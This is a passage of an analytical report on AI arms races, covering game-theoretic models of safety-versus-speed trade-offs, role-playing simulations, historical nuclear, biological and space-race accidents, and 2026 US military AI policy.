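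Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can keep new capabilities secret until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of firms that share a disaster risk, finds something similar. When the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if and only if the others did. But if the firms can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first.

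These results don't contradict the table above. A team that can't react uses information only to judge how close the race is, while a firm that can react may also use it to make its own restraint depend on its rival's. States are closer to the firm's situation because they watch each other for years, although a state might still find out about a secret programme too late to respond.

### When self-interest favours a pause

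In Armstrong's model, the worst possible outcome is worth 0, which is also what a team gets when a rival it hates wins safely. A state that expected AI to kill most of its citizens would presumably consider that much worse than coming second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this in a May 2026 preprint about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything of economic value. Two states each choose whether to race or to join a moratorium, which is a pause in development. A state's expected payoff is

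P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C].

Here s is the state's own safety level and s′ is its rival's. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser gives up nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all), and C is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe victory. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a level of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins.

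Suppose two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all race for a prize worth 1. If both pause, each has a 0.5 chance of eventually winning safely, so each expects 0.5. If one breaks the moratorium, its chance of winning rises to 0.7, but winning then carries a 0.15 chance of a disaster, which replaces the prize with a harm of C. Its expected value is 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.595 − 0.105C. It therefore gains from breaking the moratorium only if C is below about 0.9, or nine-tenths of the prize's value.

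Restraint is harder when the rival is already racing. A state that pauses has a 0.3 chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 0.3 − 0.105C. If it races too, its chance of winning returns to 0.5, but the overall chance of disaster rises from 10.5 to 15 per cent, and its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is the better choice only if C is above about 2.8. If C is between 0.9 and 2.8, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race. Each state would rather both paused than both raced, but it needs to trust its rival to pause.

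If one state leads, it can also end up pausing while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 70 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, but the laggard could raise its own chance to 50 per cent by racing while the leader paused. For values of C between about 1.3 and 1.7, the leader then pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the assumed 15 per cent. If racing carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster and still raised a state's chance of winning to 0.7, the state would gain by breaking the moratorium for any C below about 4.7. At 1 per cent, it would gain for any C below about 28. Two governments that agree about how terrible a disaster would be could therefore still disagree about a pause, because one of them considers a disaster unlikely. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent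 from surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers show that many specialists are worried, but they concern AI in general and don't estimate the danger that racing adds.

The preprint also argues that C, the perceived cost of a disaster, is rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is thin evidence, since governments can sign declarations without changing their plans. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Those ties don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to look closely at the choice of numbers.

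Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They argue that a state racing for superintelligence risks being overtaken, causing a war and losing control of its own AI. Roussel's formula includes the risk of being overtaken in P(lose) and loss of control in C, but it leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make war more likely by giving leaders less time to decide in a crisis and encouraging states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. And a state might attack if it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, such as a way to find the state's missile submarines.

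Some scholars doubt that AI would bring such an advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, a lead is worth less and a state has less reason to race. But leaders might still go to war out of a mistaken fear.

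Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States avoid provoking a race, partly because China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right about China, American restraint might keep both countries out of a race. But if China is already racing, the United States would be pausing alone, which would lower its chance of winning and remove only part of the danger.

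### One prize and a shared danger

A state or company that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but suffers only part of the damage if something goes wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much this matters for commercial AI developers. In its November 2026 model, several labs work through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. One lab will win a large commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances.

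Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the industry before a lab would accept it. The answer for a lab in a race is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is 0.75 per cent and the second 7.5 per cent, so a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut the accumulated danger by about 8.3 percentage points. A single rule for all labs would accept a month that cut it by 0.25 points, because the rule would count the whole danger and wouldn't change anyone's odds of winning.

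In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the labs would choose that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. When he starts from a 25 per cent chance instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The contest for the prize then accounts for 44 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65 per cent in the main scenario. The rest comes from each lab's neglect of the danger to others.

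The comparison between one lab acting alone and all of them acting together is more useful than the absolute numbers. If one of the three labs slowed to the speed set by a common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring. If every lab instead raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall only to about 54 per cent, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster.

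Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if they all published their technical findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the danger its research added to. But publishing findings gives a rival the means to build a system, as well as showing how advanced the system is, so states in a military contest are unlikely to accept it. Gan notes that publication would help foreign competitors, an effect his model leaves out.

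A similar imbalance could arise between states, since neither the United States nor China would bear all the harm that its AI could do abroad. But Gan's labs seek profit, while a government may care more about survival or prestige, so one can't assume that the percentages for three companies also apply to two countries.

### What players did in simulated races

Role-playing games can simulate an AI race between superpowers, which nobody can run as an experiment. In one such game, Intelligence Rising, teams representing governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

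A game normally has four teams, two representing states and two representing companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's software, and decides how to divide its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and may keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

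Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about dangers from AI. Existing groups booked the other 38, including university courses, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. These games usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

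Some of the recurring patterns fit the models well. Company teams tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and Armstrong's formula gives the highest risk for such close finishes. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising a company. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down. Players also frequently stole one another's AI models or research secrets, which none of the models discussed above includes.

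In most of the models, a race ends when somebody wins, but in the games the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. That supports Rendall and colleagues' decision to treat war as a separate danger. The facilitators also came to see it as critical to a good outcome that each state be guaranteed autonomy, whatever its political system. In Armstrong's terms, such a guarantee lowers enmity, because a state that loses the race can still govern itself.

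How often something happened in these games, such as players attacking each other, doesn't show how likely it is among real governments. The designers built competition into the rules, and they intended the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks. The facilitators, who had helped design the game, decided during play how actions turned out and how safe an advanced AI system was. Their choices therefore settled part of the relationship between racing and disaster that a researcher would want to test.

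The players weren't a random sample either. Most came through word of mouth, from groups already interested in AI, and about half of the games took place in Britain. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, which raises doubts about how well a student in London can play the Chinese leadership. The records are also incomplete. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the published patterns come largely from three people comparing their memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The games are still good evidence that informed people can end up in a dangerous race when the rules reward speed, and that they think of moves that a simple model leaves out.

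### What the models take for granted

The models treat luck, information and the harm from a disaster differently, but they share several assumptions for which the papers offer little or no evidence.

Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker, which they mention as a limitation. Real policy comes out of bargaining among armed forces, companies and politicians, and an American president faces an election every four years. A leader might race to please voters even if a pause would serve the country better, or might be unable to make a company slow down.

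Each player also knows how much danger its choices create. Armstrong's teams pick an exact probability of disaster, although no government could calculate one for a new AI system. Honest mistakes about the danger would change the results. If several developers estimated it independently, the most optimistic would probably take the least care and so be the most likely to finish first.

In most of the models, a disaster hurts everyone. This assumption may be reasonable for an AI that escapes human control, but it fits ordinary military accidents poorly. When an unreliable drone fires on its own side, the army that fielded it suffers most of the harm, and so has a strong reason to test the drone properly. The models therefore apply better to races for the most capable general AI than to everyday military uses of AI.

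The incentive to take less care also depends on a prize for finishing first. If that prize, W in Roussel's formula, is zero, breaking a moratorium never benefits a state, however little harm a disaster would do. If Jason Furman is right that AI has no finish line, states have much less incentive to race, though governments that believe there is one might race anyway.

For slowing down to be worthwhile, the extra time must also make AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold keeps rising at the same speed during a pause. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause would achieve less than this model implies. Gan tested the extreme case, in which time brings no new safety knowledge. Slowing down then only lengthens the period of danger, so the racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

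The most important assumption is that safety slows development. Armstrong's model expresses it in the formula c − s, where each unit of safety removes one unit of capability, and the later models keep some version of it. If each unit of safety instead removes k units of capability, the same derivation gives a leader's safety of min(1, lead / (k × e)), where e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If precautions don't reduce capability at all, every team chooses full safety even when enmity is 1.

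Some precautions take time, which is why the V-22's developers skipped tests when under schedule pressure. Other safety work also makes a system more useful, since a commander has little use for a targeting program that can't tell a tank from a bus. In such cases k could be close to zero or even negative. None of these papers measures k for a real AI programme, and it probably varies a lot between tasks. Checking a model that plans fuel deliveries might take a few weeks, while establishing that a frontier model will stay under human control could take years.

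## What did past arms races do to safety?

Governments have declassified many records of the nuclear arms race, so historians can compare the models' predictions with what rivals did. The V-22 crash showed that rushing can cause deaths even without a rival, so the most useful records are those that show people knowingly accepting a danger to keep up with an enemy.

### Plutonium in a hurry

The United States built the first plutonium factory during the Second World War, at Hanford in Washington state. Its reactors turned part of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which workers extracted by dissolving the fuel in acid. Dissolving it also released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution was to store the fuel for a few months before dissolving it.

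At first, Hanford's operators waited only a few days before processing the reactor fuel. According to the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, from a review of Hanford's radiation studies, the urgent demand for plutonium was the main reason most of the iodine escaped between 1944 and 1947. Hanford released about 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of it in those years. According to ACHRE, a US government inquiry into radiation experiments, Hanford's safety staff soon recognised iodine as the most immediate danger, but they didn't yet know that people would take in most of it through milk. Local residents knew nothing about the danger, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, turned down even a practice evacuation because he thought it would wreck the site's secrecy.

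The harm is hard to measure. A later study found about the same risk of thyroid disease at every radiation dose, and any increase in risk was probably too small to observe, according to the CDC's *HTDS Guide*.

Hanford became much cleaner after the war, even as relations with Moscow worsened. Advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear production in 1947, decided that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate. By 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. Cooling the fuel for 80 more days could have achieved this almost alone, since the radioactive iodine halves about every eight days and ten halvings reduce it by a factor of about 1,000.

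The wait was also less of a sacrifice than it would have been during the war. It delays the first batch of plutonium by 80 days, but after that the plant can process as much fuel each month as before. So a state racing for its first bomb gives up much more by waiting than one building an arsenal over many years. The United States also had no nuclear rival until 1949, and in Armstrong's model a large lead makes the leader more careful.

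Rivalry caused one deliberate release of radioactive gas. After detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in September 1949, American officials wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. That December, the Hanford plutonium plant switched off its filters and dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, releasing about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. Unexpected weather kept the gas nearby. Contamination on vegetation reached up to 400 times the level that experts then considered safe for permanent exposure of livestock. Hanford's manager called the risk to staff negligible but opposed a repeat, and the government kept the release, known as the "Green Run", secret until 1986.

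Soviet records show a more direct link between haste and the rivalry. *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals* (Bochkareva, 2020) describes constant pressure from leaders who wanted to end the American monopoly on the bomb. The plutonium complex at Mayak, in the southern Urals, used methods that scientists had tried only in experiments, and its staff had to work out the rest while running the plant. The first reactor had an accident in June 1948 as operators brought it to full power. They restarted it two weeks later, before finishing the clean-up, and soon had another accident. This time they broke the safety rules by making repairs while the reactor was running, because shutting it down might have made them miss the deadline.

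In 1949 a third of the reactor's workers received a radiation dose of 60 rem, twice the annual limit at the time, and a fifth received more than 150 rem. Managers and scientists knew that the work was dangerous, though not how dangerous, and some managers received high doses themselves. Bochkareva attributes many of the design mistakes to the technology being new rather than to negligence. People also kept working because they feared their own government. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, reportedly kept one list of scientists to decorate if the bomb worked and another of scapegoats to shoot if it failed (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

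Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where many of the 28,000 people in riverside villages got their drinking water. Nobody warned them, according to Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993), in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*. Researchers later counted 37 cases of leukaemia among people exposed along the river, compared with an expected 14 to 23. About 98 per cent of the radioactivity entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the rush for a first bomb can't be the whole explanation. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, points to Moscow's later demands for more bombs in less time.

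On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, an accident known as the Kyshtym disaster. The waste produced its own heat, so the tanks stood in cooling water. Some of the monitoring instruments had failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. Leaks had contaminated the cooling water, and because the plant couldn't treat enough of it, operators had started cooling the tanks only part of the time. When the cooling failed in one unmonitored tank, the waste dried out, reached about 350°C and exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. The authorities evacuated more than 11,000 people without an official explanation.

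Cochran and colleagues attribute the explosion to broken instruments and too little treatment capacity, and do not mention any order to hurry. Pressure for plutonium may have drawn money and attention away from waste storage, but that is an inference. Conditions for Mayak's workers had improved even as the arms race sped up. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, their average external dose was around 200 milligrays (about 20 rem) a year or more until 1953 and then gradually fell. It fell even though the complex had added five reactors by 1955.

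### Bombers kept in the air

Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground. It aimed to keep a third of its aircraft loaded and ready for immediate take-off, according to its successor, Air Force Global Strike Command. It also kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard.

Crews kept the plutonium or uranium core of earlier bombs apart from the high explosives until shortly before use, so a crash couldn't cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core already inside. These were ready for immediate use, but a crash could now scatter plutonium or, if enough safety devices failed, set off a nuclear explosion.

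Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that officials discussed these dangers before the best-known accidents. In 1958 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, warned that a crash might spread plutonium and force an evacuation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion "negligible", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Experts at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, were less confident. They wrote in 1959 that weapons could not be absolutely safe because they had to be ready for use, which left designers "playing percentages".

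On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two 4-megaton bombs. The break-up pulled out pins that the crew would normally have removed, and one bomb went through most of its arming steps as it fell under its parachute. A switch still set to "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb's parachute didn't open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

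The switch on the more dangerous bomb worked as its designers intended, but Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, took the incident as a warning. He wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the country and "a major catastrophe", as Connecticut Public (2013) reported. The same type of switch had failed before in other incidents, which supports his view.

The flights continued for another seven years. In January 1966 a B-52 hit a tanker while refuelling above Palomares, Spain. Seven crew members died, high explosives in some of the bombs scattered plutonium, and divers took months to recover a bomb from the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, killing one crew member and breaking up four bombs. The next day Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne-alert aircraft, according to *The Airborne Alert Program Over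 Greenland*.

These records connect the danger to the rivalry more clearly than the Hanford records do. The Joint Chiefs wanted part of the bomber force "fully armed" at all times in case of war with the Soviet Union, and they accepted the risk of crashes. That risk came from a permanent state of readiness rather than from haste, and it exposed people to a small danger every day. By 1968 missiles in silos and submarines offered another way to survive a surprise attack, so the United States gave up less by ending the flights than it would have in 1961. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, US Air Force aircraft had 25 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Some of them happened on training or ferry flights rather than on airborne alert.

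### Rivals who were further behind than they seemed

The American bomb project began largely from fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But by 1942 the German authorities had decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and their scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An American intelligence team found strong evidence of this in Strasbourg in November 1944. The plutonium plant at Hanford was just starting production, and the project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

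During the Cold War, American intelligence made two similar overestimates of Soviet forces. In the mid-1950s analysts expected the Soviet Union to have roughly 600 to 800 long-range bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200. In 1958 they predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the true number was about four.

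The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. Even after getting better information, the United States continued its build-up and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of bargaining between the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress.

The errors mattered for safety because fear of surprise attack was the main argument for keeping armed bombers in the air. When the B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, the Soviet missile force was tiny. Planners also had to consider Soviet bombers and the missiles that Moscow might soon build, so even with accurate numbers they might have wanted some aircraft on alert. But they would have had a weaker case for flying them with hydrogen bombs every day.

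### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

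Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave a second-hand account in which workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He describes a busy production plant, which fits the idea that military demand contributed to the accident, but workers in any factory could fail to pass on a message.

Rivalry explains why the Soviet biological weapons programme existed better than it explains the missing filter. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials believed it was secretly continuing, so the Soviet Union kept a dangerous plant running in a city of more than a million people.

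### Deaths in the race to the Moon

The space race shows that competition can encourage haste even when the prize isn't a weapon. On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire in their Apollo 1 spacecraft during a launch pad test. The cabin contained pure oxygen under pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch opened inwards, so the men couldn't get out in time. NASA hadn't classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. More than a year earlier, NASA's programme director had complained about delays and poor workmanship at the contractor.

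President Kennedy set a deadline for reaching the Moon by the end of the decade, largely to beat the Soviet Union. But NASA chose pure oxygen for the cabin because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler. The agency had used the gas on earlier flights without a fatal fire, so overconfidence partly explains the Apollo 1 accident.

The evidence of haste is stronger for Soyuz 1, which killed the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov that April when its parachutes failed. Three uncrewed test launches had all gone wrong, and Soviet leaders launched him anyway. Some participants later described political pressure for a success by May Day.

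Neither country flew another crew in these programmes until October 1968. The two countries hadn't agreed to pause, but because their pauses overlapped, each lost less ground to the other. NASA stopped crewed flights long enough to redesign its spacecraft for safety and still landed a crew on the Moon first, in July 1969.

### When accidents threatened a state's own forces

Nuclear rivals had military reasons to make their weapons safer as well as readier. The 1959 Sandia study warned that a nuclear accident could provoke a public and diplomatic reaction that would reduce American readiness. Officers might also mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a Soviet attack.

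In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons overseas with coded locks, which prevent anyone from using them without permission. Sandia recommended that nobody have access to a nuclear weapon alone, and a new cockpit switch required a second crew member to confirm the release of a bomb. Engineers also developed explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and sensors that let a missile finish arming only if they detect a real launch. After the accidents at Palomares and Thule, experts set a standard that the annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion should be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. American officials had described the coded locks publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt the idea, and the Soviet Union also developed such locks.

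Officers resisted safety devices that slowed them down or that they saw as a slight on their competence. A history of warhead safety by William Stevens, a former Sandia official, gives several examples (National Security Archive, 2022). The Navy protected some ship-based weapons by having the local commander hold a removable part, but this was "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it delayed firing. When Sandia's staff called their launch sensors "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

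In 1974 Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or refitted. Officials mostly delayed, and senior officials thought they could keep studying the problem because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. Congress and the Washington Post later pressed the Pentagon about another safety problem, the warhead of a short-range missile. In 1990 the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, barred that missile from bombers on peacetime alert. Rivalry explains why the weapons were on alert, but Stevens's account suggests that the delay owed a lot to officials taking criticism of the weapons personally.

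Secrecy made this kind of evasion easier. Mark Goodman, who studied American radiation releases, found that the Atomic Energy Commission gave its insurance branch a role in declassifying documents to protect itself from lawsuits. The rivals sometimes kept each other's secrets. According to Rabl, the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym explosion by 1960 but kept quiet to protect the image of the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. In 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and Moscow concealed it for 25 years. NASA already knew that oxygen fires were dangerous, but news of his death might have made it take the danger more seriously.

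Weak oversight can do great harm even without a military rival. Cochran and colleagues put the release from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, a civilian power station, at about 51 million curies, compared with 20 million from the Kyshtym explosion. Managers at both sites worked under a Soviet government that punished bad news and allowed no independent press.

Better relations later helped scientists learn from the damage. From 1994, the US government funded studies with Russian scientists that covered about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 local people. It ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025), in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*.

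### What carries over to AI

Like Mayak's engineers, AI developers often learn about a new system's dangers by running it. Governments can misjudge a rival's AI at least as badly as they misjudged Soviet missiles, because satellites can photograph a launch pad but not a model's abilities. A commander may object to a safety check that slows an AI system for the same reason the Navy objected to removable parts on submarine missiles.

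The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". One difference is that the Soviet Union needed four years to test its own bomb, while the AI company Anthropic expected others to match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months. If a short lead makes developers less careful, the leading AI companies have less room for caution than Hanford had in 1948.

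Private companies helped run Hanford, but they worked for a single customer, the government. AI companies sell to the public and compete with firms in their own country, so they might rush even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved. Customers, courts and journalists also make AI companies' accidents harder to hide than those at Mayak were. This scrutiny is weaker for classified military systems and for models that a company uses only internally.

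Some nuclear precautions are impractical for AI because it has many ordinary uses. A government can keep a warhead locked away until it is needed, but a general-purpose model is useful only if people can use it all the time. Constant use also reveals faults that might go unnoticed for decades in a stored weapon, and developers can correct many of them while the consequences are still small.

The harm in the historical cases fell mainly on workers, crews and people living nearby. The leaders who set Mayak's deadlines didn't drink from the Techa, the river Mayak polluted, so they had less reason for caution than the players in most models of AI races, who expect to share in a disaster.

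Software also spreads far more easily than bombs. A state that stole a bomb design still needed plutonium, but a thief who copies a finished AI model can run it on any suitable chips. Strategic Air Command could take its bombs off airborne alert with one order because it controlled every aircraft. A developer can withdraw or repair a model on its own servers just as quickly, but it can't make other people delete or update copies they have downloaded.

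## Are governments already trading safety for speed in AI?

Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, wrote in an AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The United States has been far more open about its priorities for military AI than governments were about safety in the nuclear arms race, where much of what historians know comes from records that governments kept secret for decades.

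A statement like that shows what a leader wants, but it doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, and skipping a test doesn't always lead to harm. In the American case, there is plenty of evidence about priorities and some about weaker procedures, but very little that connects either to an accident.

### A strategy built around speed

The strategy doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the problem of getting a system to do what people intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling officers to accept some systems that might misbehave. But managers also use it for agreement between offices, and his sentence comes in a paragraph about adoption rates and "cycle time", so he may have meant only that units shouldn't wait for everyone's approval.

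A passage headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers" bears more directly on safety checks. In it, Hegseth calls for the department to eliminate blockers in data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether he sees testing as an obstacle or wants to remove obstacles to testing. But he ends the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees at least some testing rules as obstacles. He says officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". The head of research and engineering sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

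The deadlines are short. Suppliers' newest models should be in use within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give a first demonstration. One develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each military department and command had 30 days to name a senior officer to lead AI integration and at least three more projects that would follow the same approach.

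Hegseth also now requires managers to tell his deputy each month how quickly the projects are deploying AI, and the department's AI office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The unclassified text sets no comparable measure for errors or accidents, although a classified annex might. Ranking projects by speed gives their managers a reason to see extra testing as lost time.

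Hegseth makes a reasonable case for moving quickly. He argues that AI models are becoming more robust, so a unit stuck with last year's model may have a less reliable one. He also wants feedback from operators within days, which could reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss. Moving quickly works well for a program that summarises documents, because the user can check the summary and a mistake usually does little harm, but it works badly for a program that helps to pick the moment of an attack. A new model can also fail in ways that the old one didn't, so each update makes some of the earlier testing obsolete, and 30 days leaves little time to repeat it.

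The strategy's stated reason for haste is rivalry. Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and refers to "the AI arms race", the phrase that Scharre advised governments to avoid. But he names no rival and doesn't estimate how far behind any rival is. In the race models, a state's incentive to cut safety depends heavily on its lead, but the strategy requires the same speed regardless of the lead.

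### Which checks still apply

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive laws, such as the federal one that requires operational testing of major weapons before full-scale production. But many AI tools aren't major weapons, and the rules that cover them are often departmental policies, which the board can waive. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn whether it has ever waived a testing rule.

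The best-known departmental policy covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires reviews of these weapons and of partly autonomous ones, to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. Those reviews still applied in late June 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. But a presidential memorandum earlier that month had given the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the policy. The update could tighten or loosen the reviews. Updating the policy is harder because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

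The same presidential memorandum replaced the Biden administration's guidance on AI in national security, which had listed prohibited uses and required agencies to assess and test high-impact systems. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes four pillars in the new policy. The adoption pillar directs agencies to deploy AI faster, and the assurance pillar requires AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. Safety therefore remains a formal goal, but its effect depends largely on how agencies turn it into tests.

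Military doctrine has moved further towards autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for choosing targets, which Bloomberg saw and NDTV reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a human starts each action, but the principles describe future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The stated reason closely matches a security dilemma, because the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Robert Work raised the same possibility as a question in 2016.

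The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Asked about the change, the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, because the Pentagon was describing the present. Together, the two statements suggest that today's human control depends partly on how fast American officials think their rivals are moving.

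A memorandum on defences against drones shows in more detail how officials speed up approvals. Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules:

- Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system.
- Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation.
- Approvers issue interim or time-limited permission when tests point to a low or manageable risk, so that units can use a system before the paperwork is finished.
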